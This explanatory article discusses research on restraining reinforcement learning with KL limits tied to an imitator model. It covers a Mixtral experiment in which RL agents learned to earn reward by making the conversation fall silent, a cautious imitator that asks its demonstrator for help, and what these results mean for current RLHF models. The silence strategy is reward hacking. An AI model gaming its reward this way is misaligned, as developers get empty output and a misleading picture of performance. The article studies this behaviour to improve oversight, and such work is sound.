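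Some of these events are so far off that no real system would reach them, so the growth rate matters less in practice than in the proof. But many nearer events are also simple, such as the order desk's first order from a new country, in a new currency or in a new year. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from their enormous data sets.

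A real network also lacks the ideal imitator's list of all possible programs, and it may give almost no weight to a clause that combines a rare trigger with a long search. Experiments on inductive bias suggest that training often fails to find short rules with jagged behaviour. The theorem proves only that the high-reward policy exists within the limit, and an actual reinforcement learner might not find it. In practice, it matters more whether real language models allow simple behaviour unlike their demonstrators', and whether reinforcement learning exploits it.

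### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested this with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

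The same base model, Mixtral, served as the imitator. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation at either 10 or 20 nats. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They ran three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

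The agents learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and when both sides were silent, many replies fit into one conversation. The agents used much of their budget near the start to establish this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but the agent still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

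GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The figures show how often it preferred the teacher that reinforcement learning had changed less.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain if the imitator gives that behaviour a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence. So the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral's model of them.

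They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the budget per token, but empty replies were about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20. Once the agent has used the nats needed for the switch, a longer conversation just gives it more time to benefit.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a real language model left enough probability on a simple, unhelpful pattern, silence, for reinforcement learning to exploit within a fairly tight budget. But silence wasn't simple because it maximised reward, so the result doesn't show that the best policies for a given reward are generally simple. The agents also switched to silence near the beginning instead of waiting for a new event, and the behaviour wasn't dangerous.

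### Asking the demonstrator

If an imitator cannot predict what Ruth would do after a new event, it could ask her. The 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents an imitator that does this, designed by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible candidate policies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

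Suppose there are two plausible models of Ruth. One assigns a 70% probability to a refund and 30% to a refusal, and the other assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator grants the refund 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and asks Ruth the remaining 10% of the time. If a new event led one model to assign 100% to a refund and the other to assign 100% to a refusal, the imitator would always ask her.

The guarantee depends on keeping Ruth's true policy in the set. The imitator ranks the candidates from most to least probable given the records, and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If the true policy started with weight $w$ and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta w$, that policy stays in the set for ever with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than Ruth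 would.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this cautious imitator to restrain reinforcement learning. If an agent's divergence from the imitator stays within a set limit, its divergence from Ruth does too, and it can't take an action that Ruth would never take. Candidates with a harmful clause may remain in the set, but the agent can't exploit them, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any candidate gives an action, and Ruth's true policy is one of the candidates. If the agent finds no acceptable action, it has to stop or ask.

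The cube of the imitator's probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so the probability eventually stays below 10%, or any other fixed positive level. The imitator could still ask far too often before then. If describing Ruth's policy takes 1,000 bits and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below about $2^{-1006}$, so the set could contain an enormous number of candidates.

A critic of the forum post described a case in which each wrong candidate makes its mistake at a different time. The imitator might then need a separate question to eliminate each one, so the number of questions would grow as $1/w$. The reply was that most wrong candidates would soon fail on ordinary data, many at a time. Eventually, the important quantity would be the true policy's weight relative to that of candidates that predict well until a chosen moment.

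Another participant sketched a method for a demonstrator who always acts the same way and has two possible actions. If the harmful candidates have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$ and the true policy has at least $\delta'$, the number of questions is roughly

$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta'}$$

If harmful candidates had 1,000 times the weight of the true policy, Ruth might have to answer about 1,000 questions. But the critic thought the ratio could well be $2^{100}$ or more. This is again a disagreement about program length, because the ratio depends on how many bits it takes to describe a harmful policy compared with a faithful one.

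Other problems make the method impractical for now. Nobody can compute the weights of all possible programs, and a neural network probably behaves more like one candidate program than a large set of them. Engineers could train several networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues think this may be progress, but are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. Networks trained on the same records might all make the same mistake about a new event. Someone like Ruth would also have to be available to answer, and the agent's restraint would limit how far it could improve on her.

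### Which results apply to today's models

The leading language models of late 2026 are still predictors that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning, as Cohen and colleagues described in 2025. Results about pure imitation, including Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, therefore apply directly only to the predictor before that further training.

The data bounds from Foster and colleagues and from Rohatgi and colleagues cover pretraining and fine-tuning on fixed records. They do not limit how far reinforcement learning then moves the model's behavior from that of the people who wrote those records. If the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is right, the finished model still predicts some kind of text, but a small divergence from the original predictor doesn't show that trusted people would write that kind of text.

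The theorem about unseen events concerns a predictor combined with reinforcement learning, so it is closer to how developers build their models, even though its imitator is idealised. Weakening or removing the KL constraint would not avoid the problem, because the agent could then move even further from the predictor.

Many developers apply the constraint as a penalty instead of a fixed budget. Suppose a switch in behaviour is counted once, as 20 nats, the penalty subtracts 0.1 points per nat, and each later reply scores 0.05 points more than before. The penalty totals 2 points, so the higher scores offset it after 40 replies. A penalty that works in short training conversations may therefore fail to restrain an agent that runs for days.

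For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over a task of 100,000 tokens, which is 50 times the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment.
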